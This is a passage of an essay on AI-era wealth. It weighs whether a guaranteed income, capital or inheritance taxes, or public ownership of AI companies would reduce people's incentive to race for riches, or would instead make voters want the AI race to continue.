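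A guaranteed income that people trusted would probably calm many of those who fear poverty. In the earlier calculation, five years of overwork was barely worth it for the engineer. If a guaranteed income cut the chance that her extra million would make the difference between escaping the underclass and falling into it from one in four to one in 20, she would do better to work normal hours. But she would have to believe that the guarantee would survive a change of government and the loss of her bargaining power. She would trust a law with broad support and several years of payments behind it more than a promise from Altman or Trump.

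Spreading AI wealth wouldn't persuade people who want rank to stop racing to get rich. Paying everyone $20,000 a year leaves the order of wealth unchanged, and someone who raises his target from $10 million to $50 million isn't worried about basic needs. A steep capital or inheritance tax would reduce the gains from getting ahead, but ranking higher would still have some value, especially if wealth bought political power or one of the few houses with a view of the Golden Gate Bridge. Trammell and Patel advise people who care about rank to favor investments that can move if a country raises its taxes, so some of them would respond to a tax by moving their capital.

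Public ownership could also make voters want the race to continue. An adult who received $2,370 a year from AI companies would lose money if a slowdown reduced the companies' value, much as Alaskans lose money when oil revenue falls. A fund that owned shares in the whole economy would weaken this incentive, and so would a guaranteed income that didn't depend on AI companies' profits.
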